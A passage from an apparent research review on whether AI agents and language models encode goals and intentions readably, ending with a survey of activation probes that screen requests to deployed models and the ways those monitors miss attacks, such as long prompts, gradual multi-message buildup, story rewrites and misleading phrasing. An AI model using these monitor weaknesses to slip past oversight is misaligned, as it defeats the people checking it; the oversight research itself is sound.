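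*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) describes another test of whether such plans are good enough to act on. The study probed a similar network on levels hard enough to require long-term plans. When probes replaced the network's final part, the rest could handle harder puzzles on boards larger than the 10 × 10 ones used in training.

These results show that an agent trained on reward can represent its plans explicitly, by all three standards for representation. They don't show that reward makes plans easier to read than another objective would, because Bush and colleagues did not train the same network on another objective, such as imitating an expert player. The network's design probably helped, since it reserves a group of numbers for each square. But Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a Sokoban agent with a different design, so this layout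 may not be essential.

### A partner's choice of corridor

*Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?* (Cao, 2026) adapted this approach to two agents, using a modified version of the Sokoban network. The agents start at the bottom of a 9 × 7 grid and have to reach separate goals at the top through three narrow corridors. Each agent receives its own goal but not its partner's, and both lose reward if they collide in a corridor. Agent A can therefore learn which corridor Agent B is heading for only by watching B move.

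At the start of the episode, a linear probe on Agent A's activations predicted which of three corridors was B's about as well as chance, with an F1 score of 0.344. F1 is a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms. By step five, the score had risen to 0.903. Agent A's network therefore contained information about B's goal that it could only have gained during the episode.

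The information may not have been about a goal, though. After five steps on such a small grid, B is probably close to its corridor, so a probe could do well just by detecting B's position. Bush and colleagues checked for this by training probes on the raw board, but Cao does not report a similar check. Another option would be to test the probe only when B is in the same place but heading to different corridors.

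Cao then tried to change A's behaviour by adding the probe's direction for one corridor to A's activations during an episode. If A used this representation to choose its actions, it should have acted as if B were heading for that corridor. The probabilities of A's next actions shifted slightly, but A did not change its course. Of the three directions, only the one for the right-hand corridor had a larger immediate effect than a random direction, and that effect was just 1.35 times as large.

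Cao's explanation is that a probe finds the direction that best predicts B's corridor, but the rest of the network may use a different direction. The activations pass through several nonlinear steps before A acts, and the information about B's goal may be spread thinly over many of the layer's 2,016 numbers.

For example, suppose that two of those numbers average 1 when B is heading right and −1 when B is heading left, with a noise variance of 0.1 for the first and 0.9 for the second. The first might record where B is standing. If the noise is independent, the best linear probe gives the first number 9 times as much weight as the second because it is more reliable. If A's choice of action depends only on the second number, the injection mostly changes the first, which has no effect on that choice. Switching the second number from −1 to 1 takes a change of 2, but an injection of length 2 along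 the probe's direction changes it by only 0.22.

The failure may have other causes. Bush and colleagues repeated their main edits at every step, while Cao seems to have edited only one step. If the network updates its estimate whenever B moves, it would soon overwrite a single edit. Agent A may also have gained little from knowing B's goal. Tessera, Hinckeldey, Zamboni and colleagues (2025), in *Remembering The Markov Property In Cooperative MARL*, argue that agents trained together often succeed by learning simple conventions instead of using their observations and memory. In Cao's corridors, for example, the agents could avoid collisions without inferring each other's goals if A always went first and B always waited.

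Cao also warns that the readable goal may be an artefact of the two agents sharing parameters, not an inference from what A observed. A direct leak of B's goal is unlikely, because the score starts at chance and sharing parameters doesn't give A access to B's activations. But sharing does make the inference easier. B moves exactly as A would in its place, so the network could reuse what it has learned about its own goals to interpret B. This inference might fail with a human partner or an agent that moved differently.

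Cao's results in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and serve soup together, were harder to interpret. The pre-trained agents compressed the whole kitchen into 64 numbers. Injecting a direction for "dish" lowered the team's score by 20 points, but Cao could not tell which dish the edit referred to or who was supposed to be holding it.

### When it pays to know a partner

*Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues, 2025) also used Overcooked, and avoided the problem of shared parameters by pairing its agent with separately trained partners that did not learn during the experiment. Some partners were quick at preparing ingredients and slow at serving soup, and others were the reverse. The agent could decide which job its partner did. It learned only from reward, most of it for delivering soups, and had to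 judge each partner's speed from experience.

They compared three versions of the agent, all with the same kind of recurrent network. The first trained with many partners and could assign their jobs, the second trained with only one partner, and the third trained with many partners but had no control over what they did. They then used linear probes to test whether each partner's speed could be read from the agents' activations as an episode went on.

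At the start, the probes did no better than probes trained on random numbers. Their accuracy then rose for all three agents, most of all for the one that had trained with many partners and could assign their jobs. It was lowest for the agent with no control. This fits the example of the door-opening partner, where training on reward did not push the model to infer a goal that would never change its best action. Similarly, when Mon-Williams and colleagues made the main agent faster, it settled on a way of playing that did not depend on its partner.

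The agent that trained with a single partner complicates this account. It had no need to tell partners apart during training, yet its activations contained more information about partners' speeds than the activations of the agent with no control. Some of this information may be a by-product of memory, since the agent sees an unfinished soup for longer when its partner is slow. Probing an untrained network would help show how much of the information comes from memory.

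The probes may also have detected the agent's plan. The agent tended to give partners the job they were faster at, so a record of the jobs it had assigned would reveal a lot about their speeds. Mon-Williams and colleagues did not edit the activations to see whether the agent used the partner's speeds or the plan. When they swapped the partner halfway through an episode for one with the opposite strengths, soup production recovered, and the agent gave the new partner the other job.

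These experiments were about ability rather than goals, because the agent chose its partner's job itself and so had nothing to infer about what the partner was trying to do. Letting partners choose their own jobs, and making the agent's best response depend on that choice, would come closer to testing whether reward leads agents to represent intentions.

Theory also suggests that varied demands affect what an agent represents. In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav extend Richens and colleagues' theorem about general agents to agents that see only part of their environment, provided that an experimenter can restart the environment. They prove that an agent that performs optimally on a rich enough set of goals must implicitly encode a model that predicts its observations. If the environment includes another person,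 the model must predict what the agent will see of that person, but, like a predictive state, it need not represent the person's goal as a separate variable.

Researchers can train a network directly to represent a partner's intentions explicitly. In *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026), a separate network learns from labels to estimate the probability of each intention on a fixed list, such as picking up an onion from the pile. The network's outputs are easy to read, but the intentions come from the labels, so the result is not evidence about what models learn from reward.

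### Teammates and opponents

Competitive games can also reward an agent for keeping track of others. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues trained 30 agents to play capture the flag in a three-dimensional video game, where teams score by taking the opponents' flag back to their own base (*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, 2018). They used linear probes to test for 200 features of the game, which came from 40 yes-or-no questions, each asked about five moments in the past, present and future. One question was whether the agent had recently seen its teammate.

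Many of the features were linearly readable. For example, a probe scored 91% at detecting when both flags were lying away from their bases, where guessing would score 50%. The score was 70% for a simpler agent trained by playing against itself. Agents learned about the bases and their own flag-carrying before they learned about their teammate's situation. Whether the teammate was holding the flag could be read from many neurons together after about 45,000 games, and from a single neuron by about 200,000 games.

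That neuron is an impressive example of an explicit representation, but it represents a visible fact and not an intention, since the game shows the status of the flags on the screen. The teammate's goal hardly needed inferring, because everyone on a team was trying to win. It would be more demanding to represent whether a teammate without the flag was planning to attack or defend. Besides earning reward from the game, the agents were trained to predict rewards and to control what appeared on the screen, and these extra tasks may have affected what they represented.

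In the artificial half of *Inter-brain neural dynamics in biological and artificial intelligence systems* (Zhang, Phi and colleagues, 2025), an explorer agent earned reward for visiting new squares, and a chaser agent earned reward for colliding with the explorer. The two agents had separate parameters, unlike Cao's. Classifiers could predict from either agent's activations whether its partner was approaching or escaping, but they couldn't do this for agents trained only to explore. Those agents also couldn't see their partner during training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

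Zhang and colleagues went further than most of the other multi-agent studies by testing whether the representations affected behaviour. They looked for directions in the two agents' activations that rose and fell together, and found that these directions contained more information about the partner's behaviour than the activations as a whole. When they removed the ten strongest of these directions from the chaser's activations, it collided with the explorer less often, stayed further away, and kept the explorer in view less of the time. Removing a similar amount of other activity did not significantly reduce these behaviours.

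The chaser therefore seems to use information about how the explorer moves. But approaching and escaping are movements, and the chaser could follow the explorer without representing why it moves. The explorer's goal never changed, so the chaser would have gained nothing by inferring it in each episode. To test whether the chaser can represent the explorer's goal, the researchers could give the explorer a private destination that changes each episode and reward the chaser for getting there first.

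### A language model in a grid world

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) probed GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model that OpenAI tuned with reward after next-token training. The model saw a grid written as text and had to move to a goal square one step at a time, reasoning before each move. The goal was in the prompt, so the model did not have to infer it from anyone's behaviour.

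Arghal and colleagues trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations just before and just after its reasoning. A linear probe identified what was on a square with 39.1% accuracy, compared with about 70% for a nonlinear probe. The nonlinear probe often marked several squares around the true goal as the goal, but its top prediction was less than two steps away on average, even in the largest grids (15 × 15).

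They conclude that the model encodes the map nonlinearly, but the comparison can't establish this. Their linear probe received the activations together with the coordinates of a square, and had to predict what was there. For example, a corridor might have only two squares, numbered 0 and 1, and one number in the activations, g, might give the position of the goal. The right answer for square x is then "goal" only if x = g. This is the XOR from the dinner table with the answers reversed, so a linear probe can get at most three of the four cases right. Yet a linear probe trained to predict the goal's position from the activations alone could read g perfectly.

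The same problem affects larger grids. The linear probe adds a score for the activations to a score for the coordinates, so when it compares "goal" with "open floor", it ranks the squares in the same order wherever the goal is. The nonlinear probe can rank them differently depending on the activations. The linear probe's low score therefore doesn't show whether the goal's position is linearly readable.

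After the model had reasoned, the accuracy of the reconstructed map fell from 75% to 60%, but a small transformer trained to decode the model's plan predicted the model's next move more accurately (66.5%, up from 41.5% before reasoning). For sequences of five moves or more, the activations from before reasoning gave better predictions, although accuracy was low (7.3% for five moves). Random guessing would get all five right 0.1% of the time, but this baseline is easy to beat because an agent crossing a grid often repeats the same move.

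Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model from representing its surroundings to choosing an action. An overseer who probed only the activations just before the model acted might then learn its next action but not its destination. But the map may not have been lost from the model, since the text of the grid was still in its context and a transformer can attend to earlier text.

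On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were the best available on the reconstructed map, as were 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid. Arghal and colleagues take this as evidence that many failures came from an inaccurate map rather than a lack of goal-directedness. But on open floor, two of the four possible moves usually bring the agent closer to its goal, so a mistake has a fair chance of looking sensible on a map that puts the goal in the wrong place. Scoring random moves against the same maps would provide a useful baseline.

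There was little evidence that the model used the map at the positions where the probes found it. Arghal and colleagues replaced activations with ones from a grid in which the goal or the agent was somewhere else. Replacing a single layer's activations at the probed positions did not change the model's move. The move changed only when they replaced the activations in every layer at once, either at the tokens describing the grid or at the token just before the move.

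The model's behaviour also suggests that a probe for the stated goal could miss other influences. Arghal and colleagues put a useless key in some grids. The model picked it up in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. They suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress, as in many games. If so, it probably learned the association from predicting text, and later training on reward did not remove it.

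### What a tuned model inherits

Without the same probes on the model before its reward-based tuning, none of these findings shows what the reward contributed. The problem is particularly serious for intentions, because a tuned model can keep representations that the reward never required. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, π₀. If β is the strength of this penalty and R is the reward, the ideal tuned model π satisfies

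$$\log\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\pi(y_2\mid x)}=\log\frac{\pi_0(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_2\mid x)}+\frac{R(x,y_1)-R(x,y_2)}{\beta}$$

for any two replies y₁ and y₂ to a prompt x. The starting model's preferences remain, and the reward shifts them.

Suppose someone asks whether the bank is open on Sunday, and the model can either mention the cash machine outside or give only the opening hours. If the earlier conversation suggests that the person needs cash, the starting model favours mentioning the machine by 4 to 1. If it suggests that the person is meeting a friend there, the odds are 1 to 4. Suppose also that raters always prefer the reply about the machine, by an amount that makes the last term equal to 2. Tuning then multiplies both odds by about 7.4, to 29.6 to 1 and 1.8 to 1. The raters ignored the person's goal, but the model still has to distinguish the two goals to produce these odds. A probe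 that found the goal in the tuned model would be detecting something the model had learned from next-token training.

If the reward were much larger or the penalty weaker, the model would mention the machine almost every time. The goal would then barely affect its output, and further training might erase the goal from the last layer. Reward could also have the opposite effect if raters preferred the reply that suited each person's goal, because this would increase the difference between the two cases.

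Comparing the same model before and after tuning would show which of these had happened, but it would not isolate the effect of the objective. Reward-based training also changes the text a model learns from, because the model trains on its own replies. A fairer control would train a copy of the starting model, using next-token prediction, on the replies that the reward-trained model produced during tuning. If a person's goal became easier to read only in the reward-trained model, the difference would be more likely to come from the objective.

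## Can the objective be changed to make hidden variables easier to read?

Developers can make some hidden variables easier to read by training a model to predict further ahead. In small experiments with grids and street maps, this helped linear probes find the position of whoever was moving. None of these experiments tested whether predicting further ahead also makes people's intentions easier to read. Training on intent labels is more direct, but it teaches a model what annotators think people want, which may differ from what those people actually want.

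### Predicting several tokens at once

Multi-token prediction trains a model to predict the next K tokens from its activations at each position, instead of only the next one. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, use a version of the loss that can be written as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{multi}}=\mathbb{E}_t\left[-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x_{t+k}\mid h_t)\right]$$

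Here $h_t$ is the final activation vector at position t, and $p_k$ is the prediction for the token k steps ahead. With K = 1 this is ordinary next-token training. After training, developers can discard the layers that make the extra predictions, so the finished model still writes one token at a time. According to *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), DeepSeek-V3 and Ling-V2 adopted the method, which can also speed up text generation.

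The walker in the corridor shows why multi-token prediction might help. After steps right, right and left, the next step is to the right with probability 0.68. Each later step has the same probability if the model must predict it without seeing the steps in between. Inferring the likely door improves each prediction by 0.096 bits, so with K = 8 the total improvement at that position is about three-quarters of a bit. A next-token model also makes the later predictions, but at later positions, where it can use all the earlier steps again. Multi-token prediction therefore increases the benefit of putting the likely door into a single activation vector.

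Zhong and colleagues' analysis suggests that next-token training mainly makes activations more similar for histories with the same next token. Multi-token prediction also does this for histories that reach the same token a few steps later, even if their next tokens differ. They tested this on small transformers that learned to find routes through a network of streets. For histories with different next moves but the same move after that, two-token prediction made the activations more similar than those of random pairs, by 0.21 on a scale where 1 means identical directions. With next-token training, the activations for these histories were no more similar than those of random pairs.

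This merging can also teach a model things that aren't true. In one toy example, the only routes were A to C to E and B to D to E. Two-token prediction strengthened the link from A to D, which never occurred in the data, because C and D both lead to E. In the street network, in cases chosen to expose such shortcuts, the probability the model gave to legal moves fell from 99.8% with next-token training to 98.9% with four-token prediction.

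The same experiments come fairly close to testing whether models represent goals. Zhong and colleagues compared the activations for routes with the same destination but different current positions. In random networks, the similarity of these activations rose from 0.11 with next-token training to 0.30 with four-token prediction, while the similarity for unrelated routes rose from 0.01 to 0.08. In the street network, the similarity for routes with the same destination rose only from 0.09 to 0.12. The prompt stated the destination, so the model never had to infer it from anyone's movements.

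### Predicting the model's own next state

Multi-token prediction trains a model to predict only the next K tokens. Suppose the walker enters a narrow stretch of corridor and must go straight for five steps before choosing a direction again. If the model predicts two steps at a time, keeping the likely door in its final activations doesn't improve its predictions until only one narrow step remains.

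Teoh, Tomar and colleagues proposed a way around this limit in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*. During training, a small extra network receives the current activations $h_t$ and the token that comes next, and estimates the next activations, $\hat h_{t+1}$. In its simplest form, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{latent}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{next}}+\lambda_1\,\mathbb{E}\left[\ell\left(\bar h_{t+1},\hat h_{t+1}\right)\right]+\lambda_2\,\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\left(p(\cdot\mid \bar h_{t+1})\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid\hat h_{t+1})\right)\right]$$

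The second term measures the distance ℓ between the estimated and actual activations. The third compares the token probabilities that the two sets of activations would produce. The bar on $\bar h_{t+1}$ means that training treats the actual activations as a fixed target, which discourages the model from making its activations trivially easy to predict.

When the walker is about to leave the narrow stretch, the activations must encode the likely door, because the next step depends on it. One step earlier, the small network has to estimate those activations from the activations at that step and the token for "straight ahead". That token is the same for every walker, so the earlier activations must encode the likely door too. The same argument applies to each earlier step, back to the start of the stretch. An ordinary transformer could avoid encoding the door at every step by attending to earlier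 steps when it needed them, but the small network has no access to those steps.

Teoh and colleagues prove the general result the same way. If the model predicts the next token perfectly and the small network predicts the next activations perfectly, $h_t$ must be a predictive state, a summary sufficient to predict the whole future. The proof only requires predicting one step ahead, but they also trained versions that predict several steps by feeding the small network its own estimates, which provides a richer training signal.

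The table compares the three objectives on taxi routes through Manhattan and on puzzles that require combining numbers to reach a target. The models that predicted ahead used a horizon of eight steps.

| Measure | Next-token | Multi-token | Next-latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid routes between new pairs of places | 97.0% | 98.1% | 98.7% |
| Valid routes despite random detours | 85.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
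| Same continuation after two routes to the same place | 65% | 64% | 71% |
| Effective number of dimensions in the activations | 160.1 | 57.7 | 52.7 |
| Number puzzles solved | 33.1% | 57.3% | 58.7% |

Most of the improvement comes from predicting ahead at all, since multi-token prediction nearly matches next-latent prediction on most measures. The difference was larger when the models predicted only one extra step, with next-latent prediction solving 54.8% of the number puzzles and multi-token prediction solving 39.2%. Next-latent prediction also solved nearly all of the branching-path puzzles on which ordinary next-token training had failed in Hu and colleagues' experiments.

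A test on children's stories is more informative about readability. Teoh and colleagues froze each model and trained linear probes to predict tokens up to 20 places ahead. Probes on the next-latent models did best at long distances, while those on the multi-token models got worse quickly as the distance grew. A story's future tokens depend partly on what its characters want, but none of the probes was trained to predict a character's goal.

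On ordinary text the benefits were small. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, next-latent prediction raised average accuracy on a set of multiple-choice tests from 58.82% to 59.21% but made next-token prediction slightly worse. Later work has also concentrated on performance. In *Hierarchical Latent Prediction for Language Models* (Shi, Pearce and colleagues, 2026), 1-billion-parameter models solved 8.77% of programming problems with next-token training, 9.21% with multi-token prediction and 10.58% with next-latent prediction. Adding a second, coarser state that the model predicts over longer distances raised the next-latent result to 11.33%. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Brasoveanu, Takmaz and Dotlačil, 2026) found that next-latent prediction improved grammar scores by 0.83 points in a matched comparison and made models' word predictions fit human reading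 times better.

### A hidden position on a grid

An informal 2026 experiment tested readability more directly, using small transformers that moved around a grid. Each model received the pattern of walls around it and a record of its own moves, but never its position, which it had to infer from this history. The experimenter then froze the models and trained a linear probe to predict the exact position.

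The probe scored about 0.71 on the model trained only on next-token prediction and about 0.95 on models trained to predict further ahead. Next-latent prediction did no better than two versions of multi-token prediction. It produced more compact activations, but this didn't make the probe more efficient or robust.

A strong nonlinear probe couldn't recover the position from the next-token model either. So, unlike in the dinner-table example, the information seems to have been missing from the activations the probe read, not stored there in a form that was hard to decode. The model may still have computed its position from earlier tokens when a prediction required it, but an overseer who reads only the current activations would miss it.

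With models four times as large, the linear probe did worse on the next-token model, so the gap widened. This is some evidence that the problem doesn't disappear with size, although even the larger models were tiny compared with commercial ones.

The comparison is unusually well controlled because the task and the probe stayed the same while the objective changed. But it covers only one toy task, and a grid suits predicting ahead because a model's position determines which walls it will meet next.

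Zhong and colleagues' results on Manhattan taxi routes provide a partial check. A linear probe for the current location was 92.6% accurate after next-token training and 96.4% accurate after training to predict either four or eight tokens, which cuts the errors by about half. They also added losses that tied the model's predictions to its own later activations and to the representations of the coming tokens. With these losses, the probe's accuracy fell to 94.3% for four tokens and rose slightly to 96.7% for eight, so they did not consistently help. This agrees with the grid experiment, where predicting ahead mattered more than the method used. The gain from predicting ahead was smaller than on the grid, perhaps because the taxi models were given the starting point and could keep track of the turns from there.

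### Hidden states in ordinary language models

Large language models can make some hidden variables linearly readable without a special objective. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six off-the-shelf models long strings of letters. Each string came from a hidden Markov model, a process that moves between unseen states and emits a letter at each move. An ideal observer who knew the process could calculate the probability of each hidden state from the letters so far.

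Linear probes recovered these probabilities from the models' activations. In the best layer for each process, the probes explained between 83% and 99% of the variance, while probes trained on shuffled probabilities explained almost none. The models also used this information to make predictions. When Balcells and colleagues replaced it with the probabilities for an unrelated point, the predictions became much worse, but replacing it with the correct probabilities did little harm.

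This shows that a next-token model can track a hidden variable well, including one it has to infer. But the conditions were favorable. The strings were 20,000 letters long, and the models' predictions improved for the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters before levelling off. Someone asking a bank about its Sunday hours provides perhaps a dozen words, although a language model has seen many similar questions in training. Balcells and colleagues also chose processes the models could learn to predict well, and trained a new probe for each string.

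Evidence from ordinary text is mixed. *Your LLM Knows the Future* (2025) starts from the observation that ordinary next-token models contain a lot of information about tokens beyond the next one. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) found that linear probes on three models predicted the token eight places ahead no better than a baseline that used only word frequencies. This is only weak evidence that the models had lost track of the writer's aims, because the probes had just 1,000 training examples and even a reader who knows exactly what a writer wants can seldom guess the word eight places ahead.

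### What a low loss leaves open

Hong's analysis helps explain why such results vary. The next-token loss doesn't require a model's activations to hold information that matters only later, although they may still hold it, as they did in Balcells and colleagues' experiments.

The loss also doesn't penalize a model for keeping things that are irrelevant to its predictions. Hong gives the example of a model whose activations include a number that drifts at random and never affects the output. The model can predict every next token as well as possible, but nobody could predict its activations far ahead. If the average squared error in predicting that number is 1 after one step, it is 8 after eight steps.

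Predicting the next activations isn't sufficient on its own either. If a model's activations were always the same, it could predict them with zero error, but it could do no better than guess tokens by their overall frequency. A developer who reports a low next-latent loss therefore needs to report the next-token loss too. Teoh and colleagues' method trains on both losses, and their proof requires both predictions to be perfect.

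Next-latent prediction also does not identify which direction in the activations represents a goal, so an overseer would still need labelled examples to find it.

### From positions to intentions

The grid experiment concerned the model's own position, not something in a person's mind. According to its write-up, the result also doesn't extend to deception or hidden goals, because a model may have an incentive not to represent those, and predicting ahead gives it no reason to expose them.

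The result would transfer to people's intentions only if an intention changed something the model has to predict. Each position on a grid eventually leads to different walls, but a burglar and an honest customer may behave identically throughout the record.

The effect would also have to appear soon enough. Predicting eight tokens ahead covers less than most sentences, so multi-token prediction gives a model little extra reason to keep track of a purpose that shows only three messages later. In theory, next-latent prediction has no such limit, but the guarantee assumes perfect training, and small errors at each step could gradually erase a faint clue.

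Training a model to predict a few tokens ahead might make concealed purposes harder to find, as contrastive training on replies might. If a clerk sends a cardholder and a thief the same reply, multi-token prediction would tend to make the model represent the two conversations more similarly, much as it merged routes that led to the same move. In Zhong and colleagues' taxi experiment, a measure of how precisely the models' predictions distinguished routes with different positions or destinations fell from 0.357 with next-token training to 0.298 with four-token prediction, even though the four-token models encoded the taxi's location better.

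Finally, predicting further ahead would help only if the next-token model didn't already represent the intention. If a large model already encodes that a customer wants a refund, for example, predicting ahead can't add much. The most promising cases are probably purposes that a person reveals gradually and that affect the conversation much later, as when someone asks a series of harmless questions before making a fraudulent request.

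### Training on intent labels

A developer who knows which intentions matter could train the model to report them. This means adding a linear classifier to the model and training both together on examples with an intent label y:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{next}}-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\text{softmax}(Ah+b)_y\right]$$

The second term changes the activations h so that the labels become linearly readable, whereas training an ordinary probe leaves the model frozen. The contrastive losses added in dialogue models had a similar effect, using the replies in the recorded conversations instead of labels.

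Common requests can be labelled fairly quickly. Banking77's full training set has 10,003 labelled questions for its 77 intents, or about 130 each. At 15 seconds per question, one person could label them all in about 42 hours. Labelling rare purposes would take much longer. If one question in 1,000 came from a thief, finding 100 examples would mean checking about 100,000 questions, which would take over 400 hours at the same speed. Even then, annotators would miss any thief who wrote like everyone else.

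More labels don't solve this problem, because the loss rewards agreement with the annotators. Suppose 100 customers write "Where is my card?" Seventy want to know when it will arrive, and 30 fear that someone has stolen it and want it cancelled. Annotators who see only the message label all of them "card arrival". The loss is lowest when the classifier gives that label a probability of 1 every time, even though the label is wrong for 30 of the customers. A test set labelled by the same annotators would not reveal the error.

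The model might even have information about the customer that its classifier leaves out. Next-token training could have taught it that worried customers mention when they ordered the card, since this helps predict what they write next. The classifier would learn to ignore that clue, and an overseer who relied on its output would see only "card arrival".

The rest of the model may not use the label either. Steele and colleagues found that small language models had separate directions for reporting a value and for reasoning with it. Training on intent labels could similarly create a direction that the classifier reads but that has no effect on the model's replies. A high classifier score would then be poor evidence that the model acts on the intention, so the developer would still have to edit the activations and see whether the replies changed.

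Classifiers can also learn to recognise the situation instead of the thing they are supposed to detect. *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action* tested probes meant to predict a model's future behaviour. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, probes on a Llama model scored 0.999 at identifying the subject area of the prompt, but at most 0.801 at predicting the behaviour. In five of six tests, training a probe on one subject area gave no benefit in another. Similarly, if most of the refund requests in an intent classifier's training data were about kettles, it could learn to detect mentions of kettles instead of the intent to get a refund.

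Some auxiliary targets are easier to observe than intentions. *Enhancing Visual Planning with Auxiliary Tasks and Multi-token Prediction* (2025) adds extra training tasks and multi-token prediction to models that plan a person's actions from video. The targets come from a structured set of actions, which a camera can record. A bank could also use customers' later actions as labels, such as whether they cancelled the card. The model would still be learning to predict the future, but the developer would choose which outcomes it predicts. These labels would avoid relying on annotators' guesses about the 30 worried customers, but they would miss any who wanted to cancel and gave up.

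## How far can overseers rely on a linear readout of intent?

Overseers can use a probe to pick out requests that deserve a closer look, but not to establish what a person privately wants. AI companies already screen messages with probes, because running a probe on activations the model computes anyway takes almost no extra compute. In tests, these probes catch most straightforward harmful requests. But a harmless request's subject or phrasing can also trigger them, and because harmful requests are rare, most of their alarms are likely to be false.

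### Screening requests to Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks among prompts to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The task is difficult because attackers and defenders ask similar questions. For example, the probes should flag a request for instructions on breaking into a database but not a request to explain how a famous breach happened.

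The table compares three probes with a text monitor, a language model that reads and classifies each prompt. Two of the probes are linear and score each token separately. One averages the scores over the whole prompt, and the other takes the highest value of their running average. The third probe, which Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests, first passes the activations through a small nonlinear network. It then computes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest. The text monitor is Gemini 2.5 Flash itself. All figures are percentages.

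| Test | Linear, average | Linear, highest | Selected probe | Text monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms: ordinary coding requests | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| False alarms: harmless security questions | 11.4 | 16.8 | 6.7 | 14.1 |
| False alarms: harmless security conversations | 8.2 | 75.4 | 11.5 | 19.7 |
| False alarms: very long harmless prompts | 0.5 | 13.6 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Missed: short attacks | 13.7 | 11.4 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
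| Missed: attacks inside very long prompts | 99.1 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 6.1 |
| Missed: attacks that build up over several messages | 63.3 | 5.4 | 26.3 | 13.5 |
| Missed: attacks rewritten as stories | 47.6 | 14.2 | 42.5 | 20.7 |

The probe that averages scores across tokens missed nearly every attack inside a very long prompt. Suppose a prompt has 900,000 tokens, of which 100 belong to a harmful request and score 10 each, while the rest score −1. The average is −0.999, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. Using the highest token score instead solves this problem, but then a single high-scoring harmless token can cause a false alarm.

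The selected probe avoids both extremes, although it was trained only on short prompts. Its first step is nonlinear, so its success isn't evidence that intent is linearly readable. It also missed a quarter of the attacks that built up over several messages, which matters when people reveal their purpose gradually.

The selected probe costs over 10,000 times less to run than the text monitor. Its error was 2.6%, against the monitor's 2.0%, on a combined measure that weights false alarms on ordinary requests most heavily. When the probe decided the clear cases and passed the other 8% to the monitor, the error was lower than for either alone, although the uncertainty was large. These findings informed the probes that Google now runs in Gemini. Anthropic also uses probes as a first filter, according to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026). Cunningham, Peng and colleagues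 at Anthropic found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model.

### High stakes and long sessions

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B's activations to detect conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as those about medical treatment. They trained the probes on messages that GPT-4o had written and labelled, then tested the probes on six quite different datasets, including medical records and conversations with chatbots.

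The probes had an average AUROC above 0.91, where guessing gives 0.5. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a random high-stakes conversation above a random low-stakes one. With false alarms allowed on 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones, compared with 55% for the best text monitor. The probe needed about a millionth of the computation of medium-sized monitors with similar overall performance. Adding 32 labelled examples from a new dataset improved the probe considerably.

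But a high-stakes conversation doesn't always involve a harmful intention. A worried parent and a poisoner might both ask which household chemicals are deadly, and both questions are high-stakes.

Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built a probe that keeps a running memory of the conversation. They trained it on Beam, a model from their company, Reflection AI, using over a million labelled passages, mostly from long sessions in which a model uses software tools. They set the threshold to flag at most 5% of the harmless sessions in their validation data. The probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a language model acting as a text monitor. In one simulated session, a user asked for a billing ledger to be destroyed and presented this as routine offboarding. The probe raised an alarm, but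 Kimi K3 did not.

The text monitors did better in other tests. The probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, while Kimi K3 flagged 0.03%. Text monitors were also better at recognising isolated harmful requests when few false alarms were acceptable. Running the probe slowed Beam's output by 0.6% with an extra graphics processor, or 4.8% without one.

Activations are computed from the text, so they can only make its evidence about a user easier to use. The probe's lead over Kimi K3 on long sessions therefore doesn't show that activations reveal more about users than text does. The probe had learned from a million examples labeled by a language model that read the text, while Kimi K3 had only instructions.

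*How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors that predicted whether a hint or a hidden instruction had changed a model's answer. Monitors with access to the model's original activations did only slightly better, by at most 0.014 in AUROC, than monitors that saw the same conversation processed in a different format. The original activations may matter even less for predicting a user's intent than for predicting the model's behaviour, because the user writes the message before the model computes anything.

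### Topic, request or purpose?

Probes often react to how a request is phrased. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes that distinguished malicious requests from harmless ones with over 98% accuracy. Simple classifiers that counted words and short phrases usually scored above 95% on the same data. Wang and colleagues then replaced the harmful content but kept the phrasing, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still classified 63–92% of these requests as malicious. Rephrasing the harmless versions restored accuracy to 83–100%, so the probes had evidently learned to associate the original phrasing with harm.

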